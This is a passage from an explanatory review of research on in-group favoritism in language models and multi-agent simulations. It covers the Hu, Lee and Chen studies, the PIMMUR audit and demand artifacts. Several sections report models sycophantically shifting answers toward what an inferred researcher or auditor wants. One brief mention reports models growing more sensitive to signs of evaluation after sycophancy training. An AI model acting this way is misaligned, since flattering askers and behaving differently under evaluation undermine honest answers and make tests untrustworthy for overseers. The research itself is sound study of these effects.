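The bias was strongest in base models, which have only learned to predict text. This counts against the explanation that models favor their group to please the researcher, because base models haven't been trained to please people. If training models to be helpful had created the bias, the tuned models should have more of it, but they generally had less. Hu and colleagues compared models from the same families and found that instruction tuning reduced negativity toward "they" but not warmth toward "we". Further training on human preferences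 reduced both.

Some of this difference may come from the prompts, though. Chat models given only "We are" tend to repeat themselves, so the researchers showed them a random sentence from the web and then asked for a new one. In the few models that could handle both prompts, the effect was inconsistent, as the longer prompt reduced both biases in one model and increased both in another. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the bias remaining in tuned models may be related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the other party seems to want.

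*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports similar differences in Chinese models, so the pattern is not limited to English. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in how positive the sentences were, but a gap in toxic language was more persistent.

Hu and colleagues also looked at two public collections of chatbot conversations, where the models were not answering the researchers' prompts. They found 25,395 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and the models' sentences showed the same bias. This makes it unlikely that the bare prompt created the effect, although the users were biased too and the models may have partly followed their tone.

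To test whether training text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues further trained three families of base and instruction-tuned models on social media posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Both biases rose sharply, especially negativity toward "they". The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-2 model seven times, once on all the posts and six times after removing half or all of the positive sentences about the writer's own side, the negative sentences about the other side, or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced the biases to about the original model's level or below, and the extra warmth toward "we" almost disappeared.

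*Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, concludes that the models probably absorbed these prejudices from their training data. The fine-tuning results support this, but they are not very surprising, since a model trained on angry sentences about "them" will probably write more such sentences. The test also never assigns the model to a group. The "we" in a completed sentence refers to whoever might plausibly have written it, which on the web is often a company. One model wrote "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience", where "we" clearly did not refer to the model. So Hu and colleagues show that models reproduce the way people write about "us" and "them", but not that a model told it belongs to the Blue team will favor other members.

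### Twenty agents in two groups

Lee tested whether agents treat each other differently. Each simulation ran 20 agents on a single model for 500 turns. On each turn, the program paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip about someone else or criticize. Because the pairing was random, agents couldn't seek out their own group and could show bias only in how they treated their partners.

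Ten agents belonged to a group called Kappa and ten to a group called Tilon. The general instructions described an ongoing social environment and did not mention groups. Each turn's message gave the agent a personality, such as "diplomatic and fair", a summary of its memories, and its trust scores for the other 19 agents, which ranged from 0 to 1 and all started at 0.5.

Lee compared three main conditions. With labels hidden, an agent saw its own group only as an "internal group tag" and never saw its partner's. With labels visible, the message named both groups at the top and put a group name beside every agent in the trust list. The scarcity condition kept the labels visible but let each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. Lee ran each condition 20 times, with different random seeds, on each of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the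 adjustable numbers in a network), for 360 simulations in total. An additional header-only condition kept the two group names at the top of the message but removed them from the trust list.

The table shows the trust gap (an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other) at the end of the simulation.

| Model | Hidden | Visible | Header only | Visible with scarcity |
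|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

When labels were hidden, agents couldn't favor their own group because they didn't know which group their partner belonged to. Any theory would therefore predict the near-zero result, though Lee treats it as support for a theory from human psychology that a group affects behavior only when people have it in mind. The result is still useful because it shows that nothing else in the simulation, such as the numbering of the agents, creates a gap.

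When labels were visible, every model treated its own group better. Qwen3 complimented in-group partners 14.6 percentage points more often than out-group partners, cooperated with them 15.8 points more often, and stayed neutral 30.1 points less often. OLMo had the smallest difference, cooperating 6.3 points more often with its own group. Lee reports a range of 6 to 30 points across models and actions, although the paper's abstract gives 5 to 16.

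For example, a Qwen3 agent from Kappa had a trust of exactly 0.50 in both a Tilon agent and another Kappa agent. When it met the Tilon agent, it replied with a neutral greeting. On its next turn, it met the Kappa agent and praised that agent's "willingness to engage in constructive dialogue".

The agents were cooler toward the other group, but not openly hostile. Criticism and gossip did not increase in any model when the labels appeared. In the Falcon simulations, average trust within groups stayed at 0.67 when the labels were visible, while trust between groups fell to 0.62. Lee points out that someone who only counted compliments and criticisms would miss this bias, because it lies in who receives them.

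The header-only condition retained 34 to 80 percent of the effect, depending on the model. Two mentions of the labels per turn were thus enough to produce the bias, though repeating them throughout the trust list made it stronger. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gave some agents the wrong model-family label and also found that the label in the prompt produced the effect. These results fit the idea that a group name activates a habit the model already has, but the name could equally be a hint about what the researcher wants.

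Scarcity didn't strengthen the bias in any model, and it greatly reduced the bias in Llama, Mistral and OLMo. This fits poorly with the idea that competition for resources makes groups more hostile, although Lee's agents were short of opportunities to cooperate and weren't competing for a prize. The limit also changed agents' overall behavior. Llama complimented about 93 percent of its partners under scarcity, up from about 85 percent, which left less room to treat the groups differently. Chen later tested a more direct tradeoff by letting agents keep the points they didn't give away, and found that this considerably reduced the effect of a group name.

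### How small differences become a trust gap

The trust gap depends on the simulation's rules as well as on the model. Trust rises by 0.15 after a compliment, 0.20 after cooperation and 0.10 after an accepted alliance. It stays the same after a neutral action and falls by 0.05 after gossip and 0.15 after criticism. Positive actions raise trust on both sides, so when one agent compliments another, each trusts the other more.

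For Qwen3, the extra compliments and cooperation within the group add up as follows:

0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20 ≈ 0.054

An average encounter with an in-group partner therefore built 0.054 more trust than one with an out-group partner, which matches the figure Lee reports. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs, so over 500 turns each pair met 2.6 times on average. Multiplying 0.054 by 2.6 gives an expected gap of 0.14. The actual gap was 0.100, perhaps because further encounters can't raise trust above 1. The same calculation for OLMo gives 0.03, compared with an actual gap of 0.014.

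A large trust gap can therefore arise without agents becoming more biased over time, because a small difference in treatment accumulates. The gap was still growing in every model at turn 500, so its final size partly depends on when Lee stopped the simulation.

Lee estimated the accumulation differently, using simple artificial agents that could only compliment or stay neutral. Each percentage point of favoritism in compliments added about 0.012 to the final trust gap, so 10 points produced a gap of 0.119. This rate overstates the gap for at least one real model, Llama, whose compliment rate was 11.9 points higher for in-group partners when labels were visible. That difference implies a gap of 0.14, about four times the actual 0.033. Lee reports a closer match, but gets it by combining Llama's trust gap in the visible condition with its 5.3-point difference in compliments under scarcity.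 The differences in how agents treated their partners are a better guide to the models' behavior than the trust gaps, as Lee also recommends.

Lee's effect sizes need similar care. They are values of Cohen's *d*, a difference divided by a measure of how much the results vary, and they range from 0.84 to 4.52. Lee explicitly warns against using the normal benchmarks, by which psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Those benchmarks apply to differences compared with the variation between individual people. Lee matched simulations by random seed, calculated the change in the trust gap for each match, and divided the average change by how much those changes varied. Each simulation already averages over 20 agents, so the changes vary little. For Qwen3, the average change was 0.104 and the variation about 0.023, which gives 4.52. The high value reflects how consistent the effect was from run to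 run, but it doesn't make a gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 large.

### Whether the agents were following a hint

An agent might treat the group labels as an unspoken instruction to take sides. To test this, Lee ran another 360 simulations, explicitly telling agents that sticking together could bring advantages and that competition between the groups mattered. Lee reasoned that if the agents were responding to a hint in the labels, a much stronger hint should produce more bias.

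The trust gap shrank in most models. Qwen3's fell from 0.100 to 0.049, and those of Llama, Mistral and Gemma fell from between 0.033 and 0.038 to almost nothing. Only Falcon and OLMo showed slightly larger gaps. Lee concludes that following the prompt can't be the main explanation.

That conclusion goes too far. Under the explicit instructions, Llama, Mistral and Gemma gave compliments on 98 to 99 percent of turns, so they had almost no room to show favoritism even if the hint had made them more inclined to. Talk of cohesion may have made them friendly to everyone. Lee also pushed the agents in only one direction, but the bounding method of de Quidt and colleagues would also require a push toward equal treatment. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the demand explanation, in which models do whatever the prompt seems to favor.

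Lee also recorded the reasons the agents gave for their actions. The agents mentioned Kappa or Tilon in at most 1.1 percent of their explanations when labels were hidden, but in 6.9 percent (Gemma) to 30.5 percent (Llama) when labels were visible. Mistral, Falcon and Gemma mentioned the groups more often when dealing with their own group, and Qwen3, OLMo and Llama when dealing with the other. One Qwen3 agent justified staying neutral by saying that it and its partner came from "rival groups". The standard instructions had not described the groups as rivals, so the idea must have come from the model, as one would expect if it had learned from human stories about groups.

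These explanations are weaker evidence of deliberate reasoning about groups than Lee takes them to be. The required answer format puts the reason last, so the model has already output an action when it writes the explanation. How often the explanations mentioned the groups also didn't match the size of the bias. OLMo mentioned the groups in 27.4 percent of its explanations and had the smallest trust gap, while Qwen3 mentioned them in 14.2 percent and had the largest. The explanations show that the models detected the labels and could connect them to a choice, but finding out what drove the choice requires other methods, such as measuring activity inside the model.

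### Trust scores in the prompt

A more specific objection to Lee's simulation is that each agent sees its own trust scores. If an agent happens to compliment a few members of its own group early on, their scores rise, and the agent sees the higher scores on later turns. It may then treat those members better because it trusts them rather than because of their group.

Feedback like this could make a bias larger, but it can't easily explain why the bias follows the group labels. The agents with hidden labels also saw their trust scores, yet their small chance differences never grew into a gap between the groups. Because a typical pair met so rarely, roughly a third of all turns were first meetings, when the score was almost always still 0.50. The Qwen3 agent that greeted one stranger and praised another was meeting both for the first time, with the score at 0.50 in each case. A single example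 proves little, but comparing treatment on first meetings alone would be a simple way to measure the bias without most of the feedback.

The trust list could also have influenced agents by showing group names beside every score. An agent could see that members of its own group had higher scores on average and extend that trust to members it hadn't met. The header-only condition made this much harder by removing the group names from the list, and all six models still showed a bias.

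Lee's next study, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (September 2026), avoids this problem. Chen describes it as a minimal-group experiment in which each agent decides once about recipients it has never interacted with, so there are no trust scores to feed back. Caticha and colleagues cite it as evidence that models reproduce the human result. In societies of twelve agents, Chen found that past interaction increased favoritism more in a group of three than in a group of nine, a pattern familiar from human research that Chen describes as in line with Lee's results.

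Together, the two studies make it hard to dismiss the bias as a product of feedback. The second is less convincing than the first in one respect, because dividing a reward between two labeled strangers looks much more like a psychology experiment than choosing whom to compliment does. The agent in the second study also gives up nothing by favoring its group, so the study can't show whether the bias would persist if the agent had to sacrifice something.

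### Whether small models are representative

Lee's simulation used models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Lee notes that the extra training of larger commercial models might suppress the bias or change its form, but size alone doesn't seem to remove it. In the 13 model families that Hu and colleagues tested in several sizes, larger models were no warmer toward "we" and only very slightly more negative about "they". Chen cites a 2024 study by Yan Leng and Yuan Yuan in which arbitrary groups had stronger effects on more capable models.

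*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open models of up to 72 billion parameters on a different task. Each model answered a question with one correct answer after seeing seven other agents agree on a wrong one. The prompt told the model that it belonged to Group Blue and labeled the other agents Blue or Green. The researchers counted how often the model switched from the answer it gave alone to the other agents' wrong answer.

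Without any groups, this happened in 13.3 percent of trials. It rose to 16.4 percent when the other agents were Blue and fell to 4.2 percent when they were Green, and swapping the colors gave nearly the same results. People show a similar pattern, but with a much larger rise when the majority is from their own group. In a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32 to 58 percent when the majority came from a person's own group and fell to 8 percent when it came from the other.

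This is useful evidence for a disposition, because the model is asked for the right answer and has no obvious reason to think it should side with its own group. But the effect shrank when Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason before answering. The rate was then 6.7 percent without groups, 8.0 percent with a Blue majority and 4.8 percent with a Green one. The bias may be a real habit, but one the models can mostly override by reasoning first.

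Results from stronger commercial models are mixed. In the version of Chen's task where giving is free, the label effect was 1.55 points out of 10 in gpt-4.1-nano, one of the smallest OpenAI models tested, and more than 9 points in gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra. But gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no label effect because they divided the points evenly. Those who argue that models learn a group bias can point to the tuned models in Hu and colleagues' study, where later training also seemed to weaken what the models had absorbed from human text. If that explanation is right, language models commonly start with the bias, and developers can train it away, at least for simple allocations like this one.

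## The case that prompt and setup produce the bias

Skeptics think the training that follows text prediction creates the favoritism by teaching models to treat the team names as part of the request. A study that signals its hypothesis through team names measures how well the model complies, and other wording might have produced a different "bias" or none.

### Why a model would oblige

Developers tune chat models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to agree from these ratings, though developers didn't intend it. The user doesn't have to state an opinion, because a model can often infer what someone wants from how they phrase the question. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that models became more sensitive to signs of an evaluation after fine-tuning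 made them more sycophantic.

People who fill in surveys also tend to make themselves look better than they are, which is called social desirability bias. Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2024. Salecha and Eichstaedt told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that they gave models a 100-question personality test in batches of different sizes. In batches of 20 or more questions, the models scored as more extroverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. Salecha compares this to an average person who scores in the 90th percentile for extroversion five questions later. When the researchers told the models it was a personality test, the shift appeared from the start. Paraphrasing the questions didn't remove it, so the models were probably not just recalling the wording of a familiar test.

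In the minimal-group task, sycophancy and social desirability can have opposite effects. A model trying to confirm the hypothesis will favor its own team if it thinks the hypothesis predicts favoritism, while one trying to look good will probably split the points evenly, since most people would consider that decent. Social desirability is therefore a poor explanation of favoritism, but it could explain its absence. The even splits that Chen got from gpt-6-astra and the newest Claude models may be as much a demand artifact as the lopsided ones from gpt-5.4.

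### An audit of simulated societies

The broadest evidence for the skeptics comes from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of research that uses groups of language models to simulate human social behavior. After reading 39 papers, the researchers drew up six requirements, which they abbreviate as PIMMUR. They then searched four databases and assessed 576 studies from 350 papers, using language models for most of the screening and coding.

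| Requirement | What it asks for | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain what happened in earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents toward the behavior under study | 46.7% |
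| Unawareness | Models cannot tell from the prompt what the study is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researcher compares the results with data from real people | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1 percent broke at least one requirement and only 14 (2.4 percent) met all six. For the remaining 6.5 percent, the papers left out information the auditors needed to decide. The percentages in the table exclude studies with missing information. The auditors regard these percentages as upper bounds, because a paper that doesn't fully disclose its methods probably has more problems than one that does.

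Only Minimal-Control and Unawareness concern demand, so 91.1 percent is not the share of studies with demand artifacts. Almost two thirds of the studies fail Realism, and a study can fail it by never comparing its agents with people. Interaction and Memory rule out any experiment in which each agent decides once and alone, which is how the basic minimal-group task works. The Bristol experiment, in which boys worked through their booklets without seeing one another's choices, would have failed both.

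To check Minimal-Control, the auditors had six recent models read each study's prompts and goal and judge whether the prompts steered the agents. On average, the models flagged 50.6 percent of the prompts, but they disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6-Terra flagging 72 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 percent. On 33 simulations that people also judged, the models' average agreement with them was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's abstract describes the flagged prompts as having "pre-determined the outcome", which is more than this test can establish. Showing that a sentence determined a result would require deleting it and rerunning the study.

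Part of the disagreement was over personas. The models often counted an assigned personality as steering, while the human judges saw it as a normal way to meet the Profile requirement that agents differ. Bose is closer to the models. One of Bose's personas "values group harmony highly", and Bose treats its effects as responses to an instruction because the description overlaps with the behavior the experiments measure. Lee's agents also had personalities, but one such as "diplomatic and fair" should, if anything, have made an agent treat everyone alike.

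### Five studies run again

The auditors also reran five published simulations, first with the original prompts and then with versions that met the auditors' requirements. In one, 30 agents spend 20 rounds discussing a piece of fake news that two of them believe at the start. The original study was about confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that humans often have this bias and "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". With that instruction, 56.11 percent of the agents believed the news at the end, compared with 32.78 percent without it, a difference of 23 points (95 percent confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1).

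The agents' reasoning also changed. Agents with the instruction repeated it word for word and endorsed the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification. When the story was a scientific falsehood, such as a claim about hurricanes at the equator, all the agents disbelieved it within five rounds in nearly every run without the instruction.

This is a very clear demand artifact, but an easy case, because the prompt named the behavior. A third of the agents still believed the news without the instruction, so the instruction increased the spread of belief but did not cause all of it.

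Another of the five comes closer to group bias, because it deals with friends and enemies. According to balance theory, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, relationships among three people are stable if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or, in a later version, if all three are enemies. They are unstable if one person is friends with two people who dislike each other. In the original simulation, each agent read in its prompt whom it liked and whether the other two liked each other, and then had to say whether its new opinion of one of them would be "negative or positive". Relationships were balanced in 60.7 percent of 640 runs.

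In the new version, the agents had names and personalities. They had to work out from conversation who liked whom. They described their opinions in their own words, and a program scored the descriptions as positive or negative. Only 34.4 percent of runs were balanced. The agents tended to keep their friends. An agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other would typically remark on the awkwardness and stay friends with both.

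However, the new version changed several things at once. When the auditors introduced the changes step by step, conversation alone made almost no difference. Personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 points, and hiding the relationships brought the drop to 26 points. The steps appear to be cumulative, so roughly half of the drop may have come from the personalities. Hiding the relationships concealed the theory, but it also weakened what balance theory says people respond to, because someone who doesn't know that two friends hate each other has no reason to choose between them. Deleting the team names from a minimal-group prompt has the same drawback.

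The other three reruns had mixed results:

- In a game of telephone, the original prompt asked each agent to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages drifted away from the original faster.
- In a study of herding, a model saw a list of other agents' answers before giving its own. The odds that it would switch to their answer were about one and a half times as high as when it had to pick up their opinions in conversation.
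- In a simulation of how social networks grow, a few agents collected a large share of the connections under both designs, so the main finding survived.

Soffer and colleagues used a similar list of answers to test whether a model follows a wrong majority. The herding result is a reason to doubt the overall rate of conformity they found, but less of a reason to doubt the difference between groups, because the format was the same whether the other agents were Blue or Green.

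The five reruns show that prompts can produce or inflate a striking social result in language models, so skeptics can reasonably ask for the same test on group bias. The reruns don't show how that test would turn out. None of them is a minimal-group study, they used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and the auditors didn't sample simulations at random but picked studies that had released their code and had broken Minimal-Control or Unawareness. The minimal-group prompts also contain nothing like the sentence that the auditors deleted from the fake news study. When Lee added something like it, telling agents that sticking together could bring advantages, favoritism fell in four of six models.

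### Who seems to be asking

A prompt can influence a model without giving it an instruction. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this on political opinions in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that models lean left. They gave six models questions from three standard questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. The questions stayed the same, but some prompts opened with a sentence about the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

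The main comparison used the 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. The researchers counted how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers. In a separate run on 30 of the most partisan questions, they had each model say which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats (range across models) | Model thinks the asker wants the Democratic answer |
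|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 when the asker was a conservative Republican. An asker who claimed to be a university researcher made hardly any difference. One likely reason is that the models already assume a similar asker. When the researchers asked the models to describe the probable asker, 94 percent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic, and the models often cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

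The opening sentence might have worked as an instruction to write like a conservative rather than as information about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that some of this almost certainly happened, but they point out that even without that sentence, the models named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted. They also found that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80.

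Neither point is conclusive. A model's guess about what the asker wants may just be the answer the model rates as correct. The guess would then come from the model's own leaning, much as Orne's subjects could infer the hypothesis from their own behavior. The correlation comes from only six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

Törnberg and Schimmel found a left lean in all six models, and it hardly changed when the asker was a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". They don't dismiss this lean as an artifact, but they reject the idea that a model has one political score regardless of who is asking.

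For group bias, their method is more useful than their numbers. When the asker is conservative, it is fairly obvious which answer would please them. Two team names don't make this obvious, because a psychologist testing Tajfel's theory expects favoritism, an employer would probably want fairness, and a coach might want loyalty. If favoritism in the same task changed with the apparent asker, demand would be a serious explanation for it. If favoritism barely changed, it would be much harder to explain by demand.

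### What else a group name changes

Even if a model's answers aren't shaped to please anyone, a group name could mislead the researcher, because changing one part of the prompt may also change what the model infers about other things. Gui and Toubia (2025) demonstrated this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, where gpt-4o-mini played a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price.

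Picking a price at random doesn't change a real customer's past, but a simulated customer has no past until the model makes one up. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in some of this background, it varied with the price. At higher prices, the customer had also paid more last time, a competing product cost more, and the item was further from expiring. These things may well go together in real shops, which is presumably why the model associates them. But a customer who sees a price of $6 and remembers paying $6 is in a different position from one who remembers paying $3.

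The invented background may explain why the simulated customers behaved oddly. In a survey of 991 people, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated customers were most willing to buy at middling prices and less willing when the product was cheap.

The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let *D* be the price, *Y* the decision to buy, and *u* one possible background. The experimenter wants to know what happens when someone sets the price and leaves the background alone:

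P(*Y* | do(*D*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *D*, *u*) P(*u*)

The sum runs over all possible backgrounds, and "do" means that the price was set from outside. But the model may answer a different question, which is what customers do when they happen to come across that price:

P(*Y* | *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *D*, *u*) P(*u* | *D*)

The formulas differ only in the last term, which in the second makes the likely backgrounds depend on the price. Gui and Toubia call the prompt ambiguous because it could be read as either question. A more capable model doesn't solve this, since the two questions have different correct answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* lists the problem among the threats to internal validity, meaning reasons to doubt that the treatment caused the result.

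In a minimal-group experiment, *D* is the group label, and the background is whatever the agent imagines about the situation, such as whether the groups compete, whether members help one another, or whether anyone will see the choice. Suppose a model gives its own group 8 points and the other group 2 when it imagines that they are rivals, and gives each group 5 when it doesn't. If the labels "Blue team" and "Gold team" make it imagine a rivalry in half of all runs, average favoritism is 3 points. If "Blue list" and "Gold list" make it imagine one in a tenth of runs, the average is 0.6 points. Membership is equally arbitrary in both versions, and the whole difference comes from how often the model imagines a rivalry that isn't in the prompt. Lee's Qwen3 agent, which justified its neutral response by referring to "rival groups", may be an example.

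If a model imagines a rivalry whenever it sees two team names, and favors its own side as a result, that undermines the claim that membership alone causes favoritism. People may do something similar, as Platow and colleagues' work on groups and mutual dependence suggests. The favoritism still wouldn't be a demand artifact, because imagining a rivalry is not the same as guessing what the researcher wants. Engineers would have to deal with it outside the laboratory as well.

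Gui and Toubia tried to remedy this by spelling out the background. Giving the simulated customers details such as age and income helped somewhat. But when the prompt also gave the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers are less attentive to price. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal details from 14 to 30, and the predictions improved at first and then got worse. They suspect that the model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. Telling an agent that the Blue and Gold teams are not rivals could backfire in the same way.

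Gui and Toubia's solution is to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explained that the price was random and that the customer did not know this. Prediction errors fell for every model they tested, with reductions ranging from 1 percent to more than 60 percent.

This seems to contradict the Unawareness requirement in *The PIMMUR Principles*, but the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior". In that role, the model was much like the observers whom Orne and Riecken questioned about an experiment they hadn't taken part in. The role makes sense for predicting what people will do, but it would not show how a model treats its own teammates. The change of role also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from explaining the experiment.

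### How far the criticism reaches

People who think the group bias is real can accept much of this evidence and still object to how skeptics use it. The PIMMUR auditors apply their requirements only to studies that make claims about human society, and they exempt studies that only test whether a particular collection of machines behaves in a certain way. The finding that Qwen3 agents come to trust their own group more is about machines and does not depend on a comparison with people. But Lee goes further and calls the bias "human-like", and Wang and colleagues trace it to human social data, so the audit's standards do apply to those claims.

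The auditors also distinguish between giving a cue and telling the agent to act on it. Their example is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. A study of anchoring has to show the agent a number, so the auditors' rule allows that, but it forbids telling the agent to pay attention to the number. By the same reasoning, a minimal-group study may name the groups, but it steers the agents if the prompt adds that the groups compete or that members should stick together.

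A model that reacts to a cue is therefore not necessarily reacting to a demand, although the scores look the same in both cases. Chen found that favoritism dropped when agents could keep points, which fits either explanation. The agents might have a weak group preference that gives way to self-interest, or they might infer a different purpose for the task because keeping points gives them a more obvious goal.

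Skeptics have a harder time explaining the strong bias that Hu and colleagues found in base models, which had not been trained to be obliging. They can answer that completing a sentence about "us" is a very different task from dividing points between two strangers. They can also accept that models absorb a bias from human text and still maintain that, when a chat model is given two team names and ten points to divide, a tendency to give the expected answer produces most of the bias.

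## The case that agents copy what their group was seen to do

Chen attributes most of the favoritism to the log of past rounds. Chen argues that agents favor their own group because they have seen its members do so, and that a group name has little influence on an agent that could keep the points for itself. The study covers fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, with about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million model calls.

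### How the societies worked

A standard society had eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society so that none of them could acquire a meaning. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and the program added the result to the logs of the agents involved. A Gold agent's log might show that in round 3, A7 from Blue gave that agent 4 points and A2, also from Blue, the other 6. By the end, each agent had about thirty logged events.

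Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with no memory of the earlier ones in the series. The tests came in pairs that differed in one respect:

| Test | The agent's log | The two possible recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Left out | Familiar agents, groups hidden |
| Label only | Left out | Familiar agents, groups shown |
| Log and label | Included | Familiar agents, groups shown |
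| Log only | Included | Familiar agents, groups hidden |
| Strangers | Included | Two newcomers, groups shown |
| Aliases | Included | Familiar agents under new names, groups shown or hidden |

The label effect is the difference between the results of the label-only test and the baseline, and the history effect is the difference between the results of the log-and-label test and the label-only test. Chen ran the task in a costless version, where the agent had to give all ten points away, and a stake version, where it could keep as many as it liked.

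### Giving with and without a cost

In the costless task, the group name alone added 6.23 points of favoritism on gpt-4.1-mini, and ten rounds of history added only another 0.42. When agents could keep points, the name's effect on that model fell to 1.84 and the history's effect rose to 3.77. In the costless task, the name added more than 3 points on twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models. Its effect fell on all twelve when agents could keep points, from a median of about 6 points to about 2.

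| Model | Label effect, costless | History effect, costless | Label effect, stake | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
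| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

To find out which words mattered in the prompt that gave the agent no stake in the split, Chen changed it one phrase at a time and ran each version 72 times. With the original prompt, 54 to 58 percent of the answers gave all ten points to one recipient. Deleting "you receive nothing either way" reduced this to 25 percent. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero. The agent then kept about four points, and the label effect was about 2.6. Chen concludes that a split in which the agent has no stake "invites the model to act out its group membership" and that the model mostly stops doing so when giving points away means keeping fewer.

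But deleting that sentence didn't change the payoffs, since the agent still couldn't keep anything. The one-sided splits nevertheless fell by more than half. A change in wording alone can therefore produce much of the effect that Chen attributes to the stake.

Losing a point also probably doesn't matter to a model, since it has nothing to spend points on. In tests on gpt-4.1-mini, the effects per ten points were about the same whether there were 4 coins to divide or 100. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Promising the models money for each correct answer did not detectably change their performance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model doing sums isn't choosing between its own gain and someone else's, but it makes it less likely that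 Chen's agents kept points because they wanted them.

The option to keep points may instead change what the model takes the task to be about. It makes the minimal-group task resemble the dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and someone who has no say. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that small changes to the prompt can significantly alter how models play that game. And when Gui and Toubia changed a price, the model changed its assumptions about everything the prompt left open. An agent that can keep points may similarly assume that the task is about selfishness rather than loyalty. If so, the "stake" is another cue, and the label effect falls because the two cues compete.

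Part of the fall in the label effect occurs because an agent that keeps *k* of its ten points can show at most 10 − *k* points of favoritism. Without a log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model, leaving at most 1.3 to 6.6 points for favoritism. In the phrase test, the agent gave away about six points. If it showed no favoritism with the groups hidden, a label effect of 2.6 means it gave about 4.3 points to its own group and 1.7 to the other. That gap is 43 percent of the points given, compared with about 60 percent for the typical model in the costless task. The label effect shrank, but by much less than a fall from 6 points to 2 suggests.

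The label effect that remains when agents have no log is a problem for the copying explanation, since those agents have nothing to copy. On gpt-5.4, this effect is 4.36 points, nearly as large as the history effect.

### What the record adds

When the agents had a stake, the history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of them. The effect was usually much smaller without a stake, but many models had already given 80 to 100 percent of the points to the in-group based on the label, so the log had little room to raise that share. Chen therefore does not take the smaller effect to mean that history doesn't matter in that task.

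The effect also extended to newcomers. Chen added one to each group, and the log recorded only that they had joined and had not interacted with anyone yet. On gpt-4.1-mini, having a log raised favoritism toward the newcomer in the agent's own group by 3.49 points, almost as much as for familiar agents. The agent had no favor to return to this newcomer, so it must have drawn a conclusion about the groups from the log and applied it to someone new.

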